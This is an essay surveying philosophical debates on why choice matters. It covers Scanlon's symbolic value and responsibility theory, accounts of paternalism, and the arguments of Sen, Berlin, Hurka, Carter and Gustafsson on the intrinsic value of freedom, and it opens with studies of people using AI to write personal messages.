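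People do not always mind when others use AI to communicate with them. In a two-player experiment, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found no significant difference in trust between messages openly written with AI and messages written without it. This makes sense if the reader mainly wants to know whether the other player is reliable. In the interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants even took a partner's use of AI advice as a sign of effort. One was close to tears when she discovered her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. The AI supplied advice, but it was the mother who wanted to be closer to her daughter and made the effort to ask.

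Reactions in online posts about romantic messages are less favorable. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) found far more negative than positive reactions to learning that a partner had used AI, though people who feel deceived are probably more likely to post. Some AI users thought the feeling could be theirs even if the words were not. Others replied that an apology does not really come from a person who needs AI to write it.

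All these studies measure how recipients react, and a sender can avoid a bad reaction by not mentioning that they used AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that when nobody mentioned AI, people's impressions of a sender were virtually the same as when they knew a human had written the whole message. Almost half of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. If demonstrative value were only about making the right impression, the sender would lose nothing by secretly using AI.

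There is a little evidence that people do lose something when they delegate such choices. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a study by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Scanlon would be in much the same position if he took credit for his decorator's work.

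## What does being given or denied a choice say about a person's standing?

A patient who needs an antibiotic may have no preference between two nearly identical ones. Either would cure her, and picking one would express very little about her. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that she can still value having the opportunity to choose, even if she does not intend to use it. If her doctor offers other patients the choice but not her, she can infer that the doctor thinks she is less competent or less important than they are.

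Scanlon says a choice has symbolic value when people normally make it for themselves unless they are not competent to do so. A person denied such a choice seems to fall below the normal standard, to themselves or to others. In Scanlon's example, his sophisticated friends could order him a better dinner than he would. He might still prefer to order for himself, because by handing them the menu he would publicly admit how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures.

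His friends would be right about his ignorance, so this may look like vanity. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) gives a more sympathetic example. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. They may also think their mothers choose badly, or want their clothes to reflect their own taste, but the humiliation is a separate reason to want the choice. It would remain even if a mother bought what her son would have bought.

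### Being asked and answering

Walker thinks symbolic value depends on having the opportunity to choose, not on using it. If the patient tells her doctor to pick the antibiotic, the doctor does not demean her by picking it. Scanlon's diner does not fit this view, because his friends have left him the opportunity to choose, yet he would lose standing by passing it up. Delegating a choice seems to be embarrassing when competent people usually make that choice themselves. Competent people often leave antibiotics to their doctors, but others would find it odd if a man of forty asked his mother to choose his clothes.

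In medicine, Walker's account leads to different conclusions from one based on autonomy. Suppose a patient discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he does not know what to do, and asks her to decide. She chooses no active treatment. If the patient never properly understood the risks, perhaps neither the treatment decision nor his decision to delegate it counts as autonomous. But nobody has treated him as inferior, so on symbolic grounds the doctor can follow her decision.

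Doctors must also be prepared to act on the patient's choice. Offering a choice means little if they then overrule the patient for choosing wrongly or reasoning in the wrong way. Walker infers that a hospital that lets younger patients go home against medical advice should also let older patients with declining abilities do so. Even help with deciding can be demeaning if staff think only some groups need it.

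This seems too strong if an older patient really has become worse at judging the danger. Walker accepts that it is not normally demeaning to treat people as unable to do what they cannot do, and he wants symbolic value to supplement the other reasons for choice. A hospital could therefore have good reason to stop a badly confused woman of eighty from going home, but it should then also stop an equally confused man of thirty.

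The account does not require doctors to provide whatever patients ask for. A doctor who refuses to prescribe an ineffective drug does not insult the patient, since the doctor would refuse anyone else with the same condition. The choices Walker wants doctors to respect are mostly refusals of treatment that the doctors think would help.

### What is insulting about paternalism?

Paternalism usually means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Scanlon thinks people resent it most bitterly when they disagree that the choice is foolish or the possible loss serious. They may simply have different values from the majority, yet the law brands them as less than fully competent.

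The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin explains the insult differently. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), she describes paternalism as substituting one's own judgement or agency for another person's, in matters that are legitimately theirs to control, because one thinks one's own is better. Suppose Ruth orders a sailing boat and Tomas secretly cancels the order. If he thinks she is hopeless with money, both Scanlon and Shiffrin can explain why she would be insulted. But suppose he thinks she is competent and that he is just slightly better at such decisions. Scanlon's account then has difficulty explaining the insult, since Tomas has not placed her below any normal standard, but Shiffrin's explains it easily. Her account would also apply if Tomas acted for the sake of Ruth's sister, who might have to lend her money, since Shiffrin does not require the interference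 to be for Ruth's own good.

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall bases the objection on authority. He distinguishes appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character or conduct, from recognition respect, which means giving someone's standing its proper weight in deciding how to treat them. A footballer may think a referee is terrible and still accept that the referee decides what counts as a foul. In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006), Darwall argues that paternalism is objectionable mainly because it fails to respect people's authority to demand, within certain limits, that others let them make their own choices. The decision about the boat was Ruth's, even if Tomas is right about it and admires her judgement in general.

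Darwall's account also covers interference that is not paternalistic. If Tomas cancelled the order because he envied Ruth, he would be ignoring her authority just as much. The account therefore explains well why he wrongs her, but Shiffrin's better explains why "I know better" is especially galling. Both accounts need a way to settle which decisions belong to Ruth. Scanlon relies on what people in a society normally expect to decide for themselves, which is easier to find out but can change.

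### If everyone loses the choice together

Scanlon (2019) notes in the lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility* that symbolic reasons for valuing choice depend on social conventions. One objection is that if being denied a choice is insulting only because other people have it, a government could remove the insult by denying the choice to everyone.

Tomas's posting, for example, does not mark him out as a worse graduate than the others, because his country's labour office assigns jobs to all graduates and nobody there expects a competent graduate to choose. He might feel inferior to Ruth, but only if he compares himself with people in her country. Similarly, a boy who has to wear the same school uniform as everyone else in his class is probably not humiliated, though he may be if his mother alone chooses his clothes.

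Scanlon can accept much of this. He thinks a paternalistic law is easier to justify if the mistake it prevents is so common that people can defend the law without treating any particular group as inferior. He also thinks that people who resent paternalism need not resent laws on wages and working hours, which are sometimes called paternalistic.

But treating all graduates alike does not give them the same standing as the officials who assign their jobs. Walker similarly writes that patients want the same standing as other people, including medical staff. If the labour office used a lottery, no official's judgement about careers would replace a graduate's, and this source of insult would disappear. History matters too. If graduates had chosen their own jobs until last year, and the government stopped them because it thought they chose badly, all of them could reasonably feel insulted.

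Scanlon's symbolic value gives a strong reason not to withhold a common choice from a few people, but a rather weak reason to create a choice that nobody in the society has ever had. Shiffrin's and Darwall's objections depend less on comparison with other people. If choosing a career is legitimately up to each person, an office that overrules ten thousand people is open to the same objection from each of them.

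### How the value of a choice becomes a claim on others

Scanlon's wish to avoid embarrassment at dinner gives him a reason to order for himself, but it does not show that anyone else has a duty to let him. He connects the two through contractualism, his theory that an act is right if it is required or allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The value of having a choice can make it reasonable to reject a principle that would take the choice away, but the burden of providing the choice can also make it reasonable for other people to reject a principle that requires it. A doctor can ask a patient about antibiotics in one sentence, so it would be easy to reject a principle that let doctors ask only the patients they respected.

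People value the same choice differently, which makes these comparisons difficult. Lawmakers do not know what a choice is worth to each individual, which Scanlon calls its fully individualized value. They have to use its normalized value, which is what the choice would be worth to someone with ordinary concerns and ordinary foresight, self-control and self-understanding. Letting people choose whether to have the choice would not completely solve the problem, because they would value that further choice differently too.

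Scanlon's four conditions for restricting a choice for people's own good rely on these rough common values. The likely loss must be very serious, people must be bad at avoiding it, the choice must have little demonstrative value, and the mistake must be too common for the law to single out any group. Seat belt laws seem to meet all four. Motorcycle helmet laws are harder to justify. The possible loss is at least as serious, but some riders see riding without a helmet as part of the life they have chosen, and as a minority they may feel that the majority looks down on them.

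The condition about singling out a group can also distinguish two laws with the same purpose. A tax on sugary drinks applies to everyone who buys them, while a rule against buying them with food vouchers applies only to the poor, who may reasonably ask why the government trusts everyone else to choose a drink. Supporters of the rule might reply that it is about how to spend public money, not competence. Whether this removes the insult probably depends on whether they would accept similar rules for others who receive public money, such as farmers or civil servants.

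Governments can also influence choices without removing options, for example by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. Scanlon points out in his handout that unseen influences are always present, so their presence alone is a poor objection to such nudges. He finds the case for nudges less clear where there is no definitely correct answer and people strongly disagree.

### When can people complain about what they chose?

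Scanlon uses the value of choice to explain when people are responsible for what happens to them, in the sense that they have no valid complaint against others. This kind of responsibility is different from deserving blame. On his Value of Choice theory, an outcome can be legitimate because the person had a good enough opportunity to avoid it and whatever other protection they could reasonably demand.

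Suppose a fairly equal society needs some people to work overtime and offers a bonus to anyone who volunteers. People who prefer money to leisure take the bonus, and the others go home. People's upbringing may explain who volunteers, but all of them had a choice worth having. Drafting people to work overtime would be much harder to justify. Poverty would also be harder to justify on the grounds that poor people could have worked harder, if anyone in their circumstances would have been very unlikely to do so.

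Sometimes a choice is valuable only as protection. Scanlon imagines officials who have to dig up hazardous waste and move it away from a town. They build fences, wet the waste down, cover the trucks and warn people to stay indoors. Nobody wants the opportunity to breathe toxic dust, so the warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, as the fences do. One man never hears the warning, goes for his usual walk and damages his lungs. A woman hears it, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to see what is going on, and is injured too.

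Many people would say that the woman cannot complain because she knowingly took the risk. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View. On this view, she gives up her complaint whether or not her choice was foolish. Another woman who carefully decided that finishing an outdoor project was worth the danger at her age would give up hers too.

Scanlon rejects the view because people know they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see the better option. They can reasonably want some protection from their mistakes. If officials leave out the fence to save money, they cannot justify this just by saying that anyone who was hurt could have stayed at home.

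He also argues that what matters is having a choice, not making one. Suppose his gym is closing and writes to him that it will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. He means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, yet the gym may give them away because it gave him a fair chance to collect them. But if he clicks "Agree" on a software licence without reading it, he does not owe Bill Gates half his income, even if the small print says so. He could have clicked "Don't agree", but nobody could reasonably have expected him to understand that so much depended on it.

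The theory has consequences for health care. In his handout, Scanlon objects to the view that the state should not have to treat injuries that result from avoidable risks. He argues that this would also exclude people hurt while walking near traffic, since they could have avoided their injuries by staying away, just as motorcyclists could have avoided theirs by not riding. A society has to decide which activities people may take up without losing their claim to care, and this depends on how good their reasons are for doing them. If there are too few kidneys for transplant, it may be justifiable to announce that certain behaviour will lower a person's priority. The announcement may deter the behaviour and, unlike a lottery, it gives people a chance to protect their place in the queue.

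### A warning that does harm

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve turns the hazardous waste example into an objection. He supposes that the officials can choose between policies and predict the results, but do not know in advance which residents will be harmed.

| Policy | The man who takes walks | The curious woman |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone a standard warning | Hears it and stays in | Hears it, goes to look and ruins her lungs |
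| Send fewer people a vivid warning | Never hears it and ruins his lungs | Hears it and stays in |
| Cut emissions and warn fewer people | Never hears it and coughs for a week | Hears it and stays in |

Voorhoeve thinks most people would prefer the standard warning to the vivid one because it at least gives everyone a chance to avoid harm. He argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. The warning is supposed to be valuable because it makes injury less likely, but it made the woman curious and so more likely to be injured than if nobody had told her anything.

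In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon answered that people in general have reason to want a warning, and that moral principles should rely on such general reasons because investigating each person's circumstances would be too burdensome. This answer again appeals to normalized value. Voorhoeve replies that the officials need not investigate anyone, since they already know that one resident will react in this way. Governments often use such information, for example when they put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets because pictures work better than words.

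Scanlon argued in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) that the difficulty concerns how contractualism deals with risk, and he developed this answer in *Responses to Forst, Mantel, Nagel, Olsaretti, Parfit, and Stemplowska* (2021). As long as nobody knows who the curious residents are, everyone has reason to want the warning, because as far as they can tell it lowers everyone's chance of injury. This explains why a warning is better than none, but not why the standard warning is better than the vivid one. If the town has 10,000 residents and each policy will injure one of them, everyone's risk is 1 in 10,000 under both.

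Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, adds that the warning harmed the woman as well as failing to protect her. She compares it with a vaccine that prevents a disease in everyone but gives 5% of people fatal suicidal thoughts. Those people could surely complain, even if nobody could have identified them beforehand. This seems right if a safer vaccine was available. If the only alternative was to let the disease kill half the population, their complaint would be much weaker.

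Scanlon also replies that the warning gave the woman something by putting her in a better position to decide, even though she then decided badly. He suggests another reason for reaching the uninformed man first. The officials have already spent something on warning her, and spending more to make her warning vivid would give her interests greater weight than his. But he admits that the example is a serious challenge and that he is not confident he has met it.

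Symbolic value gives the officials a reason to warn the curious woman but no reason to prefer one warning policy to the other, and Scanlon and Voorhoeve both set it aside for this example. If the officials kept the danger secret from people they thought were reckless, or put a guard outside their doors, those people could feel that the town was treating them like children. But both the standard and the vivid warning treat the woman as a competent adult, and the officials miss the man only because their leaflets run out, so neither of them is insulted under either policy.

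Voorhoeve does not accept the Forfeiture View either, although he defends it against some of Scanlon's arguments. Scanlon describes a resident who hears the warning about the waste, forgets it and is exercising outdoors when the trucks pass. Scanlon thinks this man cannot complain if the officials did enough to warn him, even though he never decided to take the risk. Voorhoeve replies that the case shows that people can lose a complaint without making a conscious choice, but it doesn't show that a conscious choice can't also make them lose one. His own objection is that the view gives too little weight to protecting people from unwise choices. It implies that the woman has no complaint under the standard warning, so the officials should choose that warning over cutting emissions to save the man a week of coughing, even though she would ruin her lungs.

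Voorhoeve proposes instead to judge people's opportunities by the outcomes they could reach and by how likely they are to choose well. The woman's chance to stay safe is worth something even though she will not take it, but the strong temptation to go and look makes it worth less. This supports the standard warning over the vivid one, and cutting emissions over the standard warning. The view fits both judgements, but it gives no way to measure the danger of choosing badly. If the man would be ill for six months instead of a week, it is unclear which policy Voorhoeve should prefer.

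Stemplowska suggests holding people responsible when they risk harm without caring about the burden they place on others. For example, someone might text while driving and expect a public hospital to deal with the result. Scanlon objects that this would require public policy to judge people's motives. He also objects that it does not explain the original example, since the woman need not have had any such attitude.

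In *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Olsaretti (2013) raises a different objection to the Value of Choice theory. She argues that it is at best incomplete and can justify only a limited class of the burdens people are left with. If Scanlon adds enough to cover the rest, she thinks, his theory may no longer differ from a plausible version of the Forfeiture View. In *Reply to Serena Olsaretti*, Scanlon (2013) responds by examining how the value of choice is supposed to help justify principles and institutions.

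In his original lectures, Scanlon accepts that people can forfeit things by choosing, but only under rules that are justified on other grounds. A person who commits a crime gives up the right not to suffer the legal punishment, provided that the law is just and gave people a fair chance to avoid breaking it. A defender of the Forfeiture View could agree that choices count only under fair conditions, and the two theories would then often have the same implications. They would still differ in the case of someone who freely ignores a clear warning when a cheap fence would have kept them out, because on Scanlon's theory that person may have a complaint about the missing fence.

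## Is freedom of choice good for its own sake?

Some philosophers and economists think freedom of choice would be worth having even if it did not improve people's outcomes, express anything about them or raise their standing. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, compares a person who fasts with one who starves because there is no food. Both go hungry, but only the first could have eaten. Sen argues that we have to distinguish the two when judging how well people are doing. He adds that the person who fasts would lose something if the food disappeared, even though he was not going to eat it.

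Standard consumer theory does not count this loss. It describes a shopper's opportunities as a budget set, all the combinations of goods the shopper can afford, and values the set by the combination the shopper picks. Suppose Tomas has £20 and buys a chicken and a bottle of wine. The theory implies that he would be exactly as well off if everything else in the shop had vanished before he arrived. In Kreps's model, he would have a reason to mind only if he did not know beforehand what he would want. Sen thinks Tomas may have lost something even if he always buys chicken and wine.

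Economists sometimes assume that a person's freedom has not changed unless the person now chooses something different. Sen replies that this confuses how much freedom people have with how much it matters to them. Tomas clearly has less freedom in the empty shop, but people can reasonably dispute whether this makes his life worse.

This dispute divides both supporters of free markets and thinkers on the left. Sen contrasts two champions of markets: Milton Friedman, who defended them mainly because they are productive, and James Buchanan, who thought the case for liberty could not rest on its results. On the left, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner valued individual freedoms for their effects on income and the use of resources, while Karl Marx wanted a society in which a person could hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon without having to become a hunter or a fisherman.

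Sen explains the fasting example by saying that choosing may itself be one of the valuable things people do. He also suggests including the alternatives in the description of what someone does, so that fasting means going hungry when one could eat. But fasting is a rather special case because it is a sacrifice, and people cannot sacrifice food they do not have. The food therefore has constitutive value, because its availability is part of what makes going hungry a fast.

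Suppose instead that two people miss lunch because they are absorbed in a novel. One has a full fridge, and the other has an empty one but never finds out. The first had more freedom, but she did not obviously have a better afternoon. Sen could reply that neither of them chose to skip lunch, so neither did the valuable thing. But then the value lies in choosing, and options matter only because people need them in order to choose.

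### When values conflict

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, starts from the fact that people disagree about the ends of life. If they agreed, they would only have to work out the means, which is a technical matter. Berlin thinks some conflict is permanent because not all worthwhile ends are compatible. In a passage that Gustafsson quotes, Berlin concludes that people will always have to choose between absolute claims, and that this gives freedom its value "as an end in itself".

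Berlin thought people need freedom even when they are not confused about what is good. Suppose one of Ruth's five job offers, in teaching, would let her help children, while another, in law, would let her defend people who have nobody else to speak for them. If these goods really conflict, there may be no best job for even an omniscient planner to find. In that case, Ruth would still need the freedom to choose.

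This gives Ruth a good reply to anyone who claims to know the right answer and wants to decide for her. It is weaker as an argument that her freedom is intrinsically good. People will always need food too, but food is still mainly a means. Having to choose between conflicting values can also be terrible, as for a parent who can rescue only one of two children, and Berlin mentions tragedy in the same passage.

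The argument is more convincing if choosing between incompatible goods is how people decide what their lives will stand for. The labour office could then assign Ruth to a job as good as any other and still deprive her of a chance to make that decision. But this is close to Raz's ideal of being part author of one's life, so it makes freedom good as part of an autonomous life rather than on its own.

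### Saying no nine times

Thomas Hurka offered a more direct argument in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). As Gustafsson explains it, Hurka thinks agency is an ideal that consists in making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. People realise this ideal more fully when they have more options. Suppose Ruth has ten job offers and accepts the one from the school. She makes it true that she is a teacher, and also that she is not a lawyer, not a banker, and so on for the nine jobs she turns down. If the school had been her only option, she would still not be a lawyer, but she would not be responsible for that fact.

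Hurka's argument applies even if the nine other jobs are no good and Ruth learns nothing from considering them. But it makes the value of her options depend on the value of agency, so someone who thinks people have no reason to determine as many facts as possible has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Gustafsson objects with the example of an employer who lets an employee keep her salary or switch to any lower one, without pressuring her to accept less. She can now say no to many salaries, and on Hurka's account this should be good in itself, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

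Hurka had already considered the objection that options add nothing if they are trivial, meaning that they do not affect the important goals that shape days or years of a person's life. But a large pay cut would affect these goals. The options need not be almost identical either. If the employee earns £40,000, her employer could offer her £30,000, £20,000 or £10,000, which would lead to very different lives. Claudia Mills has suggested that even clearly worse options can help people look back on their lives in a meaningful way. But it is hard to imagine the employee looking back fondly on the pay cuts she refused, and as Gustafsson points out, this benefit would be instrumental anyway.

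Hurka accepts that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking, so he could say that the employee gains something, but very little. He could also count only refusals of options that she had some reason to accept. This would exclude the pay cuts, but the argument would then support only options that a sensible person might take, much as Berlin's does.

It is also unclear whether this kind of agency benefits the person who has it. Wall distinguishes autonomy as a part of well-being from autonomy as an ideal of personal excellence, which might make someone's life more admirable without making it better for that person. Ruth may be more of an agent with ten offers than with one, but we would need a further argument to show that she is better off.

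### Valuing freedom without a use in mind

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter gives several reasons for thinking that freedom has non-specific value. Such value can be purely instrumental, as when Ruth wants plenty of options at forty because she cannot tell which she will need. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), Cote likewise notes that people want money only for what it can buy, but can want more of it before they have any idea what they will buy.

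Suppose Ruth has 100 freedoms and will need exactly one of them when she is forty, but nobody can tell which. If she loses ten at random, she has a 10% chance of losing the one she needs. So she has a reason to care how many she keeps, even though 99 of them will turn out to be useless. If she knew which one she would need, this reason would disappear, and she could give up the others without loss.

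In practice, people are never quite this ignorant. Ruth is much more likely to need the freedom to change jobs than the freedom to walk backwards down the high street. She should give more weight to the freedoms she is more likely to need, so a simple total of her freedoms would be a poor guide to how well she has protected her future.

Freedom could also have non-specific value as part of something else. Cote reports that Carter draws on Lawrence Crocker, who thought freedom was necessary for valuable kinds of behaviour such as taking risks, holding to principle, compromising and admitting mistakes. These can involve almost any activity. For example, one person may hold to a principle against eating meat and another to a principle about repaying debts, so no short list of particular freedoms would cover them all. The freedom to eat meat is part of the first person's holding to her principle,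 rather than a cause of it, because she cannot refuse meat on principle if she has no opportunity to eat it.

A perfect forecast of a person's choices would not remove this constitutive value. Someone who knew she would never eat meat would still need the opportunity to eat it in order to refuse it. But a person probably does not need unlimited freedom to live by principles or take risks, so beyond some point more freedom might add little of this value.

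Carter discusses Berlin's example of a prisoner who feels joy when he is suddenly released. We can explain the joy by saying that he values being free to do things in general, without supposing that he has anything particular in mind. This is some evidence that people value freedom non-specifically, but weaker evidence that they value it intrinsically, because someone who suddenly receives a large sum of money may be just as happy without knowing how to spend it.

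### Do only particular freedoms matter?

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka deny that freedom as such has value. According to Cote, they think we care only about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech, conscience and assembly. In their view, these freedoms matter because they enable people to live good lives, or because a state must protect them to show equal concern and respect for its citizens. Carter calls this view the specific-freedom thesis.

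Suppose a town makes fifty streets one-way and bans one newspaper. The traffic rules may prevent far more actions each day than the ban does, but the ban is much more serious. We can explain this by saying why it matters to read and publish what one likes, and why it hardly matters to drive down a street in a particular direction. The total amount of freedom lost may add nothing to this explanation.

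Carter agrees that if we measured freedom by the value of people's options, "more freedom" would only mean "better options", and we could drop the phrase without losing anything. But he thinks Dworkin and Kymlicka go wrong by considering only measures of this kind. His own measure depends on how much action is open to a person, whatever its value. This gives "more freedom" a meaning distinct from "better options", but it does not show that anyone should want more freedom.

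To show that, Carter needs his arguments about ignorance and autonomy, along with one about liberal politics. Liberals usually think the state should not decide which ways of life are worth living, and officials often cannot tell which options matter to whom. Carter concludes that liberals should value freedom as such, not just the freedoms officials consider worthwhile.

A supporter of the specific-freedom thesis could reply that some freedoms are useful in almost any way of life. Rawls's list of "primary goods", things that rational people are supposed to want whatever else they want, includes freedom of movement and choice of occupation. A state could protect the freedoms on this list without taking sides between its citizens or measuring their total freedom. It would still neglect a few people whose plans depend on unusual freedoms, and Carter's argument is stronger for them.

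The released prisoner's joy does not settle whether freedom of choice is good for its own sake, because he regains many important freedoms at once and can be glad without thinking of any one in particular. If the prison had instead let him choose his breakfast from 10,000 cereals, he would have had many more options but been little happier. This suggests that he cares about what the options are. Carter could answer that 10,000 cereals make much less action possible than release does, so both sides can explain why the prisoner prefers to leave.

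### A good to promote or something people are owed

All these arguments treat freedom as something good to have, like health. A different tradition, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, treats freedom as independence from other people's choices. On this view, people can set their own purposes, and others owe it to them not to interfere. The philosopher Ralf Bader argues that we should promote freedom if it is a good, but respect it if we owe it to people.

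Suppose a government could prevent a gang from locking up five people, but only by locking up one innocent person for the same length of time. If the government only wants to promote freedom, it has a reason to do this, since one person would lose their freedom instead of five. But if each person has a claim not to be locked up, the government wrongs the innocent person, and the benefit to the five does not cancel that wrong.

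Sen points out a difficulty for theories that only forbid people to interfere, such as Robert Nozick's theory of rights. If a neighbour locks Tomas in a shed and Ruth walks past with the key in her pocket, she has not interfered with anyone. But it would be odd to care about people's freedom and be indifferent to whether she opens the door. Sen therefore wants people to count violations of freedom as bad results when they decide what to do. Someone who prefers the Kantian view could add a duty to help, but would then need to say how much it requires of Ruth.

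The two views also differ about obstacles that nobody creates. Suppose a recession leaves Ruth with only the offer from the school. If options are good for her, she has lost as much as if a labour office had taken the other four offers away. Wall, who considers only how autonomy contributes to well-being, argues that the difference between human and natural obstacles to someone's options matters less than people commonly think. On the Kantian view the difference is crucial, because the labour office may have wronged Ruth and the recession has not.

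This gives a different account of what Ruth has and Tomas lacks. Tomas's life may be just as good as hers, but he can still complain that the labour office made a decision that was his to make. His complaint holds whether or not anybody took his posting as a judgement on his competence, so it is closer to Darwall's point about authority than to Scanlon's symbolic value. On this view, someone can think the office should have let Tomas choose without thinking that freedom of choice is intrinsically good.

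Carter combines the two views. He bases a right to equal freedom on the respect people are owed as equals. But if equality were all that mattered, a society in which everyone had very little freedom would be perfectly just. He therefore adds that everyone should have a certain level of freedom, which makes sense only if more freedom is at least sometimes better.

### An option nobody would take

The person who fasts rejects an option that plenty of sensible people would take, whereas every rational person would rank a dominated option below another in the same set. Sen's example, which Gustafsson quotes, is a car much like one already on offer but with a defective gearbox. Sen thinks a buyer could reasonably say that the second car does not really expand her opportunities, though it does not reduce them either. He can therefore believe that freedom has intrinsic value without believing that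 every extra option adds to it.

People who value options only as a means, or who value only particular freedoms, can agree that the defective car adds nothing, as long as they are sure that nobody would ever have a reason to choose it. If a mechanic might want it for parts, it is not dominated. Berlin's argument gives no reason to want the car either, because a buyer does not face a conflict of values when one car is simply worse.

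Hurka has to say that the defective car adds something, since the buyer can now turn down one more thing, unless he decides that some refusals do not count. Carter has to say that the car makes her freer if it lets her do anything she could not do before. If freedom is valuable as such, he cannot dismiss that gain because nobody wants the car. Cote, by contrast, thinks the quality of people's options does not affect how much freedom they have, but does affect how valuable that freedom is in itself. On that view, the buyer could be freer with the car on sale and hardly any better off.

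The option to torture someone is a harder case for Carter than the option of a bad car. He seems committed to saying that it makes the torturer's freedom somewhat more valuable, although he can say that the victim would lose far more freedom than the torturer gains. Raz avoids this problem because he thinks options contribute to the value of autonomy only if they are worth taking.

If people are owed freedom, adding an option is quite different from removing one. Nobody has a duty to put a defective car on sale, but if an official takes it off the market because he thinks Ruth is foolish enough to buy it, she can object even though she would never have bought it. The philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks that even the freedom to harm oneself has value partly for this reason, since taking it away from a competent adult for her own protection shows a lack of trust in her judgement. If the dealer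 scraps the car to make room for another, he shows no distrust of Ruth, so she has no grounds for complaint.

Sen's answer seems the most natural for those who think freedom of choice is intrinsically good, since it lets them value the food that someone refuses during a fast without having to value a broken car. But Gustafsson argues that this answer, combined with a few other claims they should also accept, leads to a contradiction.

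## Can the intrinsic value of choice be stated without contradiction?

Ruth is going on holiday and can either buy travel insurance or go without it. Gustafsson builds his argument on a choice like this one. A cautious person may prefer to buy the insurance and a thrifty person may prefer to skip it, and neither is irrational. But if the same policy is also available free, any rational person should prefer getting it free to either buying it or going without.

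Gustafsson then sets out five conditions that he thinks anyone who believes freedom of choice is intrinsically good should accept. The conditions are for ranking option sets only by how good the freedom of choice in them is, not by how well things turn out.

| Condition | Claim | In the insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rational diversity | If rational people may differ over which of two options is better, having both offers better freedom of choice than having only one | {buy, skip} is better than {buy} |
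| Insignificance of dominated options | Adding options that every rational person would rank below one already available does not improve the freedom of choice | {buy, skip, free} is no better than {free} |
| Harmlessness of expansions | Adding options and keeping the old ones never makes the freedom of choice worse | {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip} |
| Parity of no-choice situations | No set with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another set with a single option | {free} is no better than {buy} |
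| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | If {free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, and {buy, skip} as {buy}, then {free} is at least as good as {buy} |

The condition about dominated options is roughly Sen's view of the car with the defective gearbox. Parity holds because Ruth has no freedom of choice whether she is stuck with a free policy or an expensive one, so neither case can offer better freedom of choice than the other. Parity may look wrong at first because being stuck with the free policy is obviously better, but it is better because of the price.

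The contradiction takes only a few steps:

1. {buy, skip, free} contains everything in {free}, so by harmlessness it is at least as good.
2. It adds only buying and skipping, which the free policy dominates, so it is not better than {free}.
3. {free} and {buy, skip, free} are therefore equally good.
4. By harmlessness again, {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}.
5. By rational diversity, {buy, skip} is better than {buy}.
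6. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}.
7. By parity, {free} is not better than {buy}.

If F is a score for how good the freedom of choice in a set is, the conditions require that

F(free) = F(buy, skip, free) ≥ F(buy, skip) > F(buy) = F(free)

and no number is greater than itself.

In *The Metric of Opportunity*, Sugden (1998) gives the example of a dental operation with three versions: one is painful, one has side effects, and one has neither drawback. Insurance plays no role in the example. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether pain or side effects are worse, but they should all prefer the version with neither.

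Gustafsson concludes that we should give up rational diversity, and with it the intrinsic value of freedom of choice. Rational diversity is the only one of the five conditions that requires any set to be better than another. If every set scores zero, the other four hold. But someone could accept the theorem and reject a different condition instead, so the argument is only as strong as the case for each of the other four. Sugden put a similar worry to Gustafsson. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting also shows that some attractive conditions conflict, yet few people conclude that democracy has no intrinsic value. Gustafsson replies that democracy is probably valuable only as a means, and that in any case we have little reason to accept one of Arrow's conditions.

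### Do worse options add anything?

Hurka would reject the condition about dominated options, because on his ideal of agency Ruth gains something from each extra option she can turn down. Gustafsson's counterexample is an employee whose boss lets her take a pay cut. A supporter of Hurka could reply that the lower salaries improve her freedom of choice but make her situation worse in some other way, which hides the gain. Gustafsson answers that it is hard to see how they would make it worse, since she will ignore the offer and keep her current salary.

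He also has a more general argument, which uses near-duplicates. Suppose Ruth has to take a free policy, and the insurer then lets her pick from three free policies that differ only in their reference numbers. She has gained nothing it would be rational to care about. Now the insurer starts charging for one of the policies and removes all the cover from another. Ruth still has three options, {buy, skip, free}, but it would be strange if making two of them worse had improved her freedom. If neither adding the duplicates nor making two of the policies worse was an improvement, {buy, skip, free} cannot be better than {free}.

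Cote (2021) rejects both steps of this argument. Even with three nearly identical policies, Ruth is responsible for a tiny difference in how her life goes, and being responsible for one's life is valuable. Once two of the policies get worse, her choice could make a large difference to her life, so she is responsible for much more. It does not matter that only one choice is sensible. People often choose irrationally, and someone who avoids doing so may take pride in it. Others may enjoy making a foolish choice to annoy the people who call it foolish.

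The point about the second step is more serious. Making two policies worse also makes the three options less alike, and many people think that variety matters. Gustafsson anticipates something like this, and says that an option adds valuable variety only if it has some relevant attribute that the set lacked. The free policy already offers both cover and no cost, and the other two add an expense and a risk. If bad attributes counted, the employee's lower salaries would also add valuable variety, because they would add poverty. But Cote could accept even that, so the argument from near-duplicates still relies on the salary example.

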